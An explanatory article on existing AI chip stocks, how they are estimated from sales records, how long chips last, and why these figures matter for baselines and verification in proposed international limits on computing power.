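# Existing AI chip stocks and hardware lifespans as a baseline problem for limits on computing power

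## Limits on AI chips and the stock that already exists

Companies train and run modern AI systems on specialised processors called AI chips. Several proposals for slowing AI development, or for keeping it below some level of danger, would limit how many of these chips factories may make, how many anyone may hold, or what their owners may compute with them. Chips suit this purpose better than the other ingredients of AI. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that electricity has many other uses, while data and algorithms take up very little physical space. AI chips are also expensive and come from very few places. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits on them (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch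 a GPU*).

Any limit on new AI chips would come after chipmakers had already sold a large stock of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total computing capacity sold by early 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. The chips keep working for years, and nobody outside the companies that own them knows exactly how many each country holds. How much this stock would weaken a limit on new chips is disputed.

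### AI chips, FLOP and H100-equivalents

Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, and most of these operations can run at the same time. An AI chip, also called an accelerator, handles thousands of them at once, while an ordinary processor handles only a few. Examples include Nvidia's H100, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the price of an H100 at about $30,000 and says AI chips are tens to thousands of times faster at AI work than a home computer's processor. An H100 also needs the power and cooling of a data centre, so private individuals rarely own one.

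Anyone counting the existing AI chips first has to decide which chips qualify. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that no bright line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of AI progress, counts roughly any chip at least a quarter as efficient as an H100.

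The standard measure of computing work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Researchers measure a training run by its total FLOP and a chip by its FLOP per second. An H100 can reach 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but often good enough.

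Large training runs need thousands of chips. Scher and colleagues calculate what 16 H100s could do, assuming 8-bit numbers and chips that achieve half their peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. Each chip then performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so the 16 together would finish a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week and a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in two years. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose training took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, would have taken them six years. On the same assumptions, a developer would need about 117,000 H100s to complete 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 100 days. Baker and colleagues reserve the term "large-scale" for AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, and they note that by early 2025 the leading developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands.

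AI chips differ so much in speed that simply counting them is misleading. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a chip's peak speed as a multiple of an H100's. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) compares peak speeds on 8-bit numbers. On this measure, Amazon's Trainium2 counts for about two thirds of an H100, and Google's much older TPU v3 for about one sixteenth. Scher and colleagues use 16-bit speed instead. This makes little difference for most recent chips, but an old chip that runs no faster on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones scores twice as high under the 16-bit definition. Neither definition accounts for memory or the links between chips. Both matter for training, though Scher and colleagues think they matter less than raw speed.

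### Production, holdings and use

An agreement can limit the production of AI chips, total holdings of them, or their use. A production cap limits the flow of new chips each year. A stock limit caps how many working chips a party may hold at any given moment, whether running or in storage. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited fleets in this way and required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. A use limit restricts what chips may compute but not how many a party may make or hold. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 similarly banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons but did not require any warheads to be removed.

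Proposals for AI often combine different kinds of limits. The draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is a limit on use. It also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities, which limits unmonitored holdings. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals and found a cap on chip production in only two.

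A production cap by itself stops a country's stock of chips from growing but does not reduce it. Suppose a country owns one million H100s and buys another 500,000 every year, until an agreement stops all production on 1 January. A year later, if no chips have broken, the country owns one million H100s instead of 1.5 million, and it can still train any model it could train before the agreement. Suppose also that the country had hidden 50,000 of its chips before the agreement began. Inspectors at chip factories would not detect those chips or their use. At the speeds given above, the hidden chips could perform about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days, some four hundred times the largest training run that Scher and colleagues would allow.

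Whether existing chips matter depends on how much computing power dangerous AI requires, and one group of researchers has argued both ways. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) outline a "Chip Production Moratorium", which would limit the supply of new chips but not the use of existing ones. They argue that the hardware for dangerous AI may not exist yet. They cite forecasts that AI computing power would grow tenfold within two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so a halt to production would cut off most of the capacity that developers expect to use. Rival states could also verify the halt easily, because chip factories are large, expensive and fragile. In their view, controlling existing chips would help but may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades.

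Four months later the same three researchers, with one more colleague, published the draft treaty, which requires finding the existing chips. They answer the objection that new production will soon dwarf the old stock by arguing that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. In the example above, the 50,000 hidden chips are 5 per cent of the country's holdings. If those holdings grew to ten million and all the new chips were monitored, the hidden share would fall to half a per cent, but the hidden chips could still train the same models as before.

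The two positions are less opposed than they look, because both depend on whether the world's existing chips can produce dangerous AI. A production cap doesn't need to cover those chips if they can't, but otherwise it comes too late unless something else controls them. Barnett and colleagues themselves say that the moratorium's effectiveness depends on how soon governments enact it, and chipmakers have kept selling chips since they wrote that.

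### The baseline problem

An agreement that covers existing AI chips needs a baseline against which inspectors can check later reports. Setting that baseline requires knowing how many chips exist, where they are, and how long they will last. The number determines how much computing power a production cap leaves in place, and the location determines whether inspectors can reach it. Lifespan is easier to overlook, but it determines how long an error in the count matters. If every chip wore out within three years, a hidden stock would soon stop working, whereas chips that ran for fifteen years could outlast the agreement.

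Proposals usually begin with a baseline declaration, in which each party lists its holdings when the agreement takes effect. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a general method of locating the chips once, through self-reports and physical inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then keeping them under observation with security cameras or secure features in the chips. Baker and colleagues would have organisations declare both the large clusters they own and what they use them for. Declaring ownership is less sensitive, because a list of data centres is of little direct value to a competitor, while a declaration of use contains a company's trained models and algorithms. A list could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where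 their nuclear weapon bases were.

A declaration is correct if everything it states is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. A government that reports 40,000 chips at a site holding 60,000 has made an incorrect declaration. If it reports that site accurately but omits another one, its declaration is correct but incomplete.

Correctness is easier to verify than completeness because the declaration lists the sites to inspect. Inspectors can visit them, count the chips and check the serial numbers against the declaration. Verifying completeness means ruling out chips everywhere else, and a search of a hundred undeclared buildings that finds none rules them out only in those buildings. Even honest parties have no simple way to prove that they are hiding nothing. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and they warn that this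 suspicion could undermine the whole agreement.

An incomplete declaration also weakens limits on use. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's work into checking that declared computing follows the rules and checking that no undeclared computing takes place, in either declared or hidden clusters. They reason that a violator will choose the route least likely to be discovered, so the whole system is about as good as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of catching a forbidden training run in a declared data centre and a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre. A careful violator would build the hidden one, so the system's real chance of success is 30 per cent, and better cameras in the declared data centres would not raise it.

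Nuclear inspectors faced this problem first. *The Changing Nature of Safeguards* (Hooper, 2003), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), recounts that the agency could reliably confirm what states declared but had little ability to detect what they left out, until the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq in the early 1990s forced a reform. Disarmament negotiators had already faced a harder version of the problem. By 1955, governments on both sides of the Cold War had acknowledged that no known inspection method could account for all the fissile material (the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons) that their factories had already produced.

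### Three tasks for a verifier

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. From this they derive three tasks for inspectors. The first is to keep monitored chips within the rules, so that no violations occur at monitored facilities. The second is to track new chips from the factory, so that every chip that matters ends up in a monitored facility. The third is to find existing undeclared chips and either monitor or dismantle them. The eight proposals in their survey deal mostly with the first task.

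Two of these tasks have a crude fallback. If inspectors cannot tell what a monitored data centre is computing, they can cut its power. If they lose track of new chips, governments can halt production, since only a handful of factories would have to stop. Finding undeclared chips has no such fallback, because nobody can switch off a machine whose location is unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this task is the most likely to become unmanageable as violations require less computing power.

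If inspectors track every new chip, no more chips can reach hidden facilities, so inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when a party enters the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten think full tracking is feasible today because so few companies make the essential parts, although they acknowledge that thieves could still take small numbers of chips in transit.

This holds only from the day tracking begins. Every chip made while governments negotiate adds to the stock that inspectors will later have to find, which is one reason Barnett and colleagues want international tracking to start well before any halt.

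It also assumes that the size of a dangerous cluster stays fixed, which seems doubtful. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms have historically cut the computation needed to reach a given AI capability to a third each year, and their draft restricts research partly to stop this trend. If the trend continued for three years, a task that once took 10,000 H100s would take about 370. Inspectors who had ruled out hidden clusters of 10,000 chips when the agreement began would have to search again for clusters of a few hundred.

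## How the installed stock changes after production is capped

The stock of AI chips is the sum of each past year's production multiplied by the share of those chips that still work. While production grows quickly, that share hardly affects the total. Epoch AI leaves failures and retirements out of its totals because new capacity arrives far faster than old capacity disappears. After production stops completely, only failures and retirements change the stock.

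The examples below count chips in H100-equivalents and assume that sales grew at a steady rate until the day the limit took effect.

### The age of the stock

Epoch AI estimates from sales records that AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, capacity doubles every seven months. Suppose chipmakers sold 100 units of capacity in the year before an agreement. They would have sold about 30 units the year before, then about 9, 3 and 1 in each earlier year, and almost nothing before that. The total is about 143.5 units, 70 per cent of which is less than a year old. In general, if capacity grows g times a year, the share less than a year old is 1 − 1/g.

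Real sales are less regular than this, but they lead to the same conclusion. Epoch AI's sales table adds up to 16.5 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2025. Chipmakers sold 11.6 million of these, or 70 per cent, in the preceding twelve months. Another 24 per cent were between one and two years old, and only 6 per cent were older. The table slightly undercounts older chips because its figures for Amazon, AMD and Huawei start in 2024.

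The stock left after a halt would therefore be young, and possibly younger than these figures suggest. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that states expecting a prohibition might stockpile chips beforehand. If stockpiling doubled the last year's sales from 100 units to 200, the stock would reach 243.5 units instead of 143.5, and 82 per cent of it would be less than a year old.

### A complete halt

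How fast a frozen stock shrinks depends on how chips fail. A simple assumption is that every chip lasts exactly five years. The stock on the day of the halt then consists of five yearly batches of 100, 30, 9, 3 and 1 units. The oldest batches fail first and are also the smallest, so after two years the stock has lost only 4 units and about 97 per cent remains. After four years only the batch of 100 is left, about 70 per cent of the original stock, and all of it fails during the fifth year.

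The other assumption is that chips fail at random, at a rate of 9 per cent a year whatever their age. The share still working after t years is then e<sup>−0.09t</sup>. About 64 per cent remains after five years, and the stock takes 7.7 years to halve.

The table gives the percentage of the stock still working under both assumptions, with two variations.

| Years after the halt | Five-year life, past growth 3.3× a year | Five-year life, past growth 2.25× a year | 9% a year fail at random | 30% a year fail at random |
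|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 98 | 91 | 74 |
| 2 | 97 | 93 | 84 | 55 |
| 3 | 91 | 82 | 76 | 41 |
| 4 | 70 | 57 | 70 | 30 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 22 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 41 | 5 |

The first variation is slower growth before the halt. Several estimates of annual growth fall below 3.3 times. The world's stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and a November 2026 figure from Epoch AI puts growth over a year at 2.6 times. AI 2027 forecast 2.25 times. At 2.25, only 56 per cent of the stock is less than a year old when production halts, so more of it reaches the end of a five-year life soon afterwards. The difference is modest for the first two years after the halt and largest in the fourth. If chips fail at random, the growth rate makes no difference, because old chips are no more likely to fail than new ones.

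The second variation is a much higher failure rate. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that 30 per cent of computing capacity wears out each year, a figure derived from the Titan supercomputer's processors. At that rate, half the stock is gone in 2.3 years. The assumed lifetime therefore matters far more than the assumed growth rate, especially for an agreement meant to last longer than four years.

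### A cap at the last year's output

If chips last five years, capping production at its latest rate still lets the installed stock grow to about 3.5 times its starting size in four years. The industry has been tripling its capacity every year, so the first batches to retire are tiny compared with the 100 units added each year. The stock reaches 1.7 times its starting size after one year and 2.4 times after two. It stops growing after four years, when the retiring batches are as large as the new ones.

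Slower past growth lowers this ceiling to about 2.8 times, because output in the last year before the cap is then a smaller share of the stock. Longer-lived chips raise the ceiling. If 9 per cent fail each year, failures balance additions only when the stock reaches about eight times its starting size, though reaching five times would take a decade. To keep the stock constant from the first day at that failure rate, governments would have to cap production at about an eighth of the last year's output.

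The effect of a cap also depends on the unit it uses. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that the speed of a single chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015. If an agreement capped the number of chips and this trend continued, each year's permitted chips would be faster than the last. After five years the stock would have about 18 times its original capacity instead of 3.5 times.

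### Better algorithms on the same chips

Better algorithms can make a frozen stock more useful. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "effective compute" for the computation a developer performs multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If efficiency improves by a factor of *a* each year, a frozen stock's effective compute after *t* years, relative to its starting level, is its surviving share multiplied by *a*<sup>*t*</sup>.

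Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, puts today's growth in algorithmic efficiency at 3 times a year and uses 1.5 for a scenario in which an agreement restricts AI research. With five-year lives, 97 per cent of the stock survives the first two years. It could then do the work of 8.8 times the original stock at the faster rate, or 2.2 times at the slower one. Even if chips failed at *GATE*'s rate, the surviving 55 per cent could do the work of 4.9 times the original stock at the faster rate, or 1.2 times at the slower one. With efficiency growing 1.5 times a year, a stock loses effective compute only when more than a third of its chips fail in a year.

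Both rates are uncertain. The 1.5 is an assumption, since no government has restricted AI research in this way. For current progress, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 from the falling price of running models, which is a related but different quantity. Epoch AI's best guess is 10, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. The highest estimate, about 60, is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* and is for how quickly the computation needed to match an existing level of capability falls. At 10 times a year, two years of progress would make the surviving stock equivalent to 97 times the original. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

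A halt may itself slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gains from new methods depend heavily on the size of the training run. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, a decade of progress may have cut the necessary computation only 20-fold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field as a whole. Most of the measured gain came from two changes that help more in larger runs, chiefly the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. If that pattern holds, part of the measured progress depends on training runs getting larger and would fade once they stopped growing.

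The evidence for this is thin. Epoch AI points out that the experiments went no higher than 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP and that the results for large models are extrapolations across five further orders of magnitude. It also attributes much recent progress to better training data, which would still help if the chip stock were frozen. Training runs could also keep growing for years after chip production halts, because developers could use a larger share of the existing chips. The largest known run, by Epoch AI's count in mid-2026, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. In principle, 15 million H100-equivalents running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second each could perform that much computation in nine hours.

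### An error in the baseline

Suppose the world holds 20 million H100-equivalents and the baseline declarations miss 5 per cent of them, or one million. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second each, the missing chips could together perform 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second. They would reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, twice the largest known training run, in about 12 days. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, then after two years the same chips could match the result of that 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP run in little more than a day, or in about five days if efficiency grows by a factor of 1.5 a year.

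Twenty million chips is a conservative total. If the stock grew 2.6 times in a year, the 15 million chips of early 2026 would become nearly 40 million, and a 5 per cent error would then amount to about two million chips.

The 12-day estimate rests on the unrealistic assumption that all the missing chips work as one cluster. The largest data centre known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. By Parshall's figures, 16 H100s with their servers and cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, so a million would need about 1.6 gigawatts. Satellites readily detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, according to Parshall, and 10 megawatts can power about 6,000 H100s. To stay below that size, an owner would have to spread a million H100s over more than 160 sites.

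In an ordinary training run, all the machines process a batch of data, combine their results and update the model before starting the next batch. They do this so often that scattered chips deliver less, because slow links between them leave them waiting. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, write that until recently developers had to concentrate the computing power for the most advanced models at a single site. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while and exchange updates only occasionally, but this takes some extra computation.

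Nobody has measured how much efficiency is lost by splitting training across sites for the largest models, so Parshall estimated it with a simulator. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP spread over two years would need 155 sites of 128 chips if splitting lost no efficiency, 174 with that loss included, and 193 with a limit on memory as well. With sites of 16 chips, the number needed rises from 1,235 to almost 34,000 under the memory limit. Each site must hold a complete copy of the model, so sites with little memory can train only a small model, which needs much more computation to reach the same performance. Splitting a run is therefore a serious handicap for very small sites but only a moderate one for sites of a hundred chips or more.

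A violator can also make up for lost speed by training for longer. Today a training run longer than about four and a half months is hardly worth starting, because a later run on better chips with better methods would overtake it. Parshall calculates that under an agreement that slowed progress in both chips and methods, runs of up to two years would make sense. In a two-year run, about 20,000 H100s, or 2 per cent of the missing million, could complete 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP even at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

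Chips in storage perform no computation until someone installs them, which requires servers, network equipment, cooling and power. They still belong in the baseline because their owner can install them later.

A hidden stock of constant size also becomes a larger share of the total as declared chips retire. One million hidden chips in a total stock of 20 million make up 5 per cent. If the 19 million declared chips fail at 9 per cent a year, about 12 million remain after five years and fewer than 8 million after ten, so the hidden share rises to 8 per cent and then 11 per cent. The hidden stock stays at one million only if its owner repairs or replaces every chip that fails, perhaps from a reserve. If hidden chips fail as often as declared ones and are not replaced, their share stays at 5 per cent. An agreement that made parties dismantle declared chips would raise the hidden share faster.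 Scrapping half of the original 19 million would immediately lift it to almost 10 per cent.

### Repair, power and uninstalled chips

The model counts every failed chip as permanently lost, but technicians can repair some. Parshall expects a group of 16 chips to need roughly one visit from a technician each year. If repairs saved half of the failed chips, annual losses would fall from 9 per cent to 4.5 per cent, and the stock would take 15 years to halve instead of 7.7. Owners could also take parts from dead machines. Parshall considers a state that solders memory from other devices onto AI chips, though to run larger models rather than to make repairs. If an agreement allowed owners to replace failed chips one-for-one with new ones, the stock would not shrink.

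A single failure rate is a simplification, because two batches of chips in the same machine can age quite differently. On Titan, the processors that operators installed in 2017 to replace failed ones lasted significantly longer than the originals.

Electricity supply limits how much of the stock can run. Epoch AI observes that chips sit in warehouses where the grid cannot supply enough electricity to run them. A halt in chip production would gradually ease this shortage, because utilities could keep building power plants while the number of chips stopped growing. The computing power in use could therefore rise for a time even as the stock shrank.

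Chips that buyers have not yet installed would also add to the capacity in operation after production is capped. Epoch AI's figures record sales, and chips go into service some time later. In its table, the three months to September 2025 account for 24 per cent of all capacity sold up to then. If installation takes three months, a halt to production at the end of that September would have left almost a quarter of the stock still to be installed, and the capacity in operation would have grown by nearly a third over the following three months.

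## Counting AI chips from sales records

There is no public register of AI chips, so outsiders have to estimate the stock, mostly from what chipmakers tell their shareholders. The fullest public count is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of the chips the main designers have delivered each quarter since 2022. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has also built datasets on who owns the chips, who uses them and where they are.

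### From revenue to H100-equivalents

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI computing capacity. It reports its revenue every quarter but does not regularly publish how many chips it sells. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from the revenue of Nvidia's data-centre division and subtracts networking equipment, which leaves $102.3 billion for the fiscal year to January 2025. Epoch AI then divides each quarter's revenue among chip models using what Nvidia's executives tell investors. In spring 2025, for example, they said that Blackwell, then the newest generation, made up nearly 70 per cent of this revenue. Dividing a model's revenue by its estimated average price gives the number of chips sold, and multiplying that number by the chip's speed relative to an H100 gives H100-equivalents.

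Nvidia began selling the B300, a Blackwell chip, in mid-2025. For July to September of that year, Epoch AI's table lists B300 sales of about $23.3 billion at $43,000 a chip, or 541,000 chips. Each has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so together they added 1.37 million H100-equivalents.

The price in this calculation is uncertain, because Nvidia publishes no price list for its leading AI chips and large customers negotiate discounts. Epoch AI considers anything from $38,000 to $49,000 plausible for a B300. The same revenue would mean 612,000 chips at the low price and 475,000 at the high one.

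Counting Google's TPUs takes more steps. Google designs them and buys them through Broadcom, another chip company, which reports its total AI revenue. Epoch AI estimates how much of this revenue comes from custom AI chips and subtracts what other customers spent, leaving $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google in 2024 and roughly $12 billion in 2025. Google was the only direct buyer, so there was no market price. Epoch AI instead adds up the cost of a TPU's parts and assumes that Broadcom keeps about 60 per cent of the selling price, so a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. For the TPU v7, this method gives a price of about $12,000. One semiconductor research firm estimated $8,000, and at that price the same spending would have bought 50 per cent more chips.

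The evidence for the other makers is patchier. AMD combines its AI chips with ordinary server processors in its accounts, so Epoch AI has to guess the split in most quarters. Amazon has disclosed a total for its main chip, the Trainium2. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts, whose estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department's figure) to about 800,000. Epoch AI uses the higher number and suspects the lower one covers only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. Even with a firm chip count, Huawei's total computing power would be uncertain, because published speeds for the Ascend 910B, one of its two main models, range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second.

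### How accurate the estimates are

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed shipment figures that provide a rare check on the method. He said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwells through October 2025, excluding sales to China. The Blackwell figure counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately, so it amounts to 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8 per cent too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15 per cent too low. Because a Blackwell is so much faster than a Hopper, the model's total falls short of Huang's by nearly 900,000 H100-equivalents.

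The Hopper result is also not fully independent of Nvidia's disclosure. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes a bug that made the model use higher prices than intended. Fixing it raised the estimated number of Hoppers above the number Nvidia disclosed, and Epoch AI responded by raising its price assumptions slightly. The Blackwell comparison is a better test because Epoch AI left that gap unresolved.

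Epoch AI made a larger error with Amazon's Trainium2 chips. It first estimated that there were 2.5 million, based on satellite images of two large data centres, Amazon's statements and assumptions about the two sites' share of the total. In February 2026 Amazon reported 1.4 million, and Epoch AI cut its estimate to match. The difference is about 740,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for all the AI chips Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025. In January 2026 Epoch AI had revised its TPU model, which raised its estimate of Google's capacity by 36 per cent but added only 5 per cent more chips, because it now thought that Google had moved to faster TPUs sooner.

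Epoch AI gives 90 per cent confidence intervals where it can, and most span about a factor of 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate. The intervals for Nvidia's chips are narrower. For the third quarter of 2025, the interval for Nvidia's B300 runs from 461,000 to 638,000 chips, while the interval for Google's new TPU v7 runs from 24,000 to 78,000. Adding many estimates cancels some of the errors, but not those with a common cause, such as an assumed price that is too low in every quarter.

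The database also omits some makers of AI chips, including Meta, Microsoft, Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. Meta says it has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, most of them probably much weaker than an H100. Epoch AI believes that all the missing makers together account for less than 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power, partly because a company as large as AMD in this market would be hard to overlook. The missing chips could still amount to one or two million H100-equivalents.

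AI chips need special memory and advanced packaging, so the supply of these parts offers a separate check on the sales-based count. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* calculates how many of these parts the estimated sales would have used and compares the result with industry estimates of supply. A serious overcount of chips would imply more memory than the industry could have made.

Errors of this size are minor in a study of the industry's growth but serious in a baseline. Even a 5 per cent error in the world total would be as large as the million hidden chips in the earlier example. Comparing a declaration with sales estimates can therefore reveal an error of a third, but it can't confirm that the declaration is complete.

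### World totals and growth

In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated Nvidia's chips alone at about 4 million H100-equivalents. Its January 2026 total of more than 15 million covered five chipmakers, so part of the increase came from counting more companies. That total was already a few months out of date when it was published, because the latest accounts from Nvidia and Broadcom ended around October 2025. Epoch AI has since estimated cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents, more than 10 million of them sold in 2025.

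Growth has slowed from its peak but remains fast. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023, which helps explain why Epoch AI's earlier trend, fitted to sales since 2022, was higher, at 3.3-fold a year. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant, and Epoch AI notes that they may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not booked sales of its next chip, Rubin, by July 2026. If the stock grew 2.6-fold in 2026, in line with Epoch AI's latest annual figure, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by year's end.

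Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of the capacity sold since 2022, and Google and Amazon account for much of the rest. The table shows the makers' sales from July to September 2025, calculated from Epoch AI's data. Amazon's entry is half of Epoch AI's revised estimate for July to December 2025.

| Maker | Chips sold | Share of chips (%) | H100-equivalents | Share of capacity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
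| Nvidia | 1,032,000 | 42 | 2,373,000 | 64 |
| Google | 781,000 | 32 | 796,000 | 21 |
| Amazon | 325,000 | 13 | 219,000 | 6 |
| AMD | 114,000 | 5 | 203,000 | 5 |
| Huawei | 200,000 | 8 | 132,000 | 4 |

According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, with a combined capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents. That is almost the same number of chips as in the earlier figures in the table, but 2.5 times the computing power.

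### How the unit changes the count

Nvidia's share in the table is 42 per cent by number but 64 per cent by capacity, so inspectors who counted the chips in a data centre would also need to know each chip's model.

Converting the count to H100-equivalents adjusts only for raw speed. Epoch AI counts an H200 as one H100-equivalent because it performs as many operations per second as an H100. But the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80. It also reads that memory faster, at 4.8 terabytes per second instead of 3.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. Amazon's Trainium2 has roughly as much memory as an H100 but only two thirds of its speed, so a million of them count as about 670,000 H100-equivalents. If the unit were based on memory, they would count as about a million.

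Memory matters most during inference, when people use a finished model. To produce each piece of text, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, and they often spend more time waiting for data than calculating. Large models also run on many chips at once, so the links between chips can slow them down too. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), Li proposes an index that accounts for memory and these links. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, applies the index to the sales data. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents was 4.6 times its level a year earlier, compared with 2.6 times when measured by 8-bit speed. On these figures, the average H100-equivalent became almost 1.8 times as useful for running agents over the year.

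An agreement that limited H100-equivalents would therefore let owners run more copies of a model under the same limit by buying chips with more memory and better links. This matters less for training, which depends more on raw speed.

The number format can matter too, particularly for chips with poorly documented specifications. The Siyuan 590, made by the Chinese company Cambricon, counts as 0.26 of an H100 on the 8-bit figure that Epoch AI uses. A slide reportedly from a talk by the company's co-founder gives a 16-bit speed that would make it 0.35. Using that figure would raise Cambricon's output, measured in H100 equivalents, by about a third.

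### Owners, users and sites

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of this capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. These are shares of H100-equivalents, so their share of the number of chips may differ. Epoch AI found that Google held the most capacity because of its own TPUs.

Epoch AI's ownership data assign 15.7 million of 20.2 million units to named owners. These units also appear to be H100-equivalents, which measure capacity, because the total matches Epoch AI's count of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold. The remaining 4.5 million, or 22 per cent, fall under "Other". Epoch AI says most of this is Nvidia hardware, and according to its *FAQ*, the most important group of owners is probably smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI.

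The sellers of these chips know who bought them, and a government with the power to demand sales records could probably identify many of the owners, but outsiders can't. The 4.5 million H100-equivalents, running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second each, could in principle do as much computation in about 31 hours as the largest training run known in mid-2026.

The owner of an AI chip is often not its user. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic do not own the chips they use. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major company devoted to AI development that owned most of its computing power. A baseline declaration by owners would therefore list many of the chips behind the leading models under cloud companies, and a rule about training would also have to apply to those companies' customers.

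In September 2026 Epoch AI added estimates of chip use by five leading developers, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). For OpenAI, it estimates the number of chips from power capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives an example in which OpenAI adds 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sells equal numbers of two chips, one drawing 1,500 watts and the other 1,000. The model assigns 60 megawatts to the first and 40 to the second, which gives 40,000 chips of each type. This assumes that OpenAI buys the same mix of chips as other buyers. Epoch AI thinks that most AI computing power probably goes to users other than the leading developers, so even perfect figures for these five would leave most of the stock's use unexplained.

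Location is the hardest of the three to establish from public records, although researchers have made quick progress. Epoch AI's dataset of large data centres once covered about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power. By September 2026 it covered an estimated 44 per cent, at 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If the world stock was then close to 40 million H100-equivalents, more than 20 million were at sites outside the dataset or not yet installed. The largest data centres are the easiest to find, so each further percentage point of coverage will probably require adding more sites than the last.

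### What sales records leave out

Epoch AI's total includes chips in buyers' warehouses, but the sales data don't distinguish these from chips in use. The total excludes finished chips that Nvidia has not yet delivered. If an agreement took effect in the middle of a quarter, inspectors would have to look for the undelivered chips at factories, at warehouses and in transit.

Epoch AI does not subtract failed or scrapped chips from its total, so the total is an upper estimate of how many of the recorded chips still work.

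Resale can make the ownership data wrong while leaving the world total correct. When a cloud company sells its old servers to a broker, Nvidia earns nothing, so its accounts do not change. The chips now have a new owner and are perhaps in a new country, but the ownership data would still list them under the first buyer unless one of the parties announced the sale. Old chips are the most likely to be resold, and the records on them are also the least complete.

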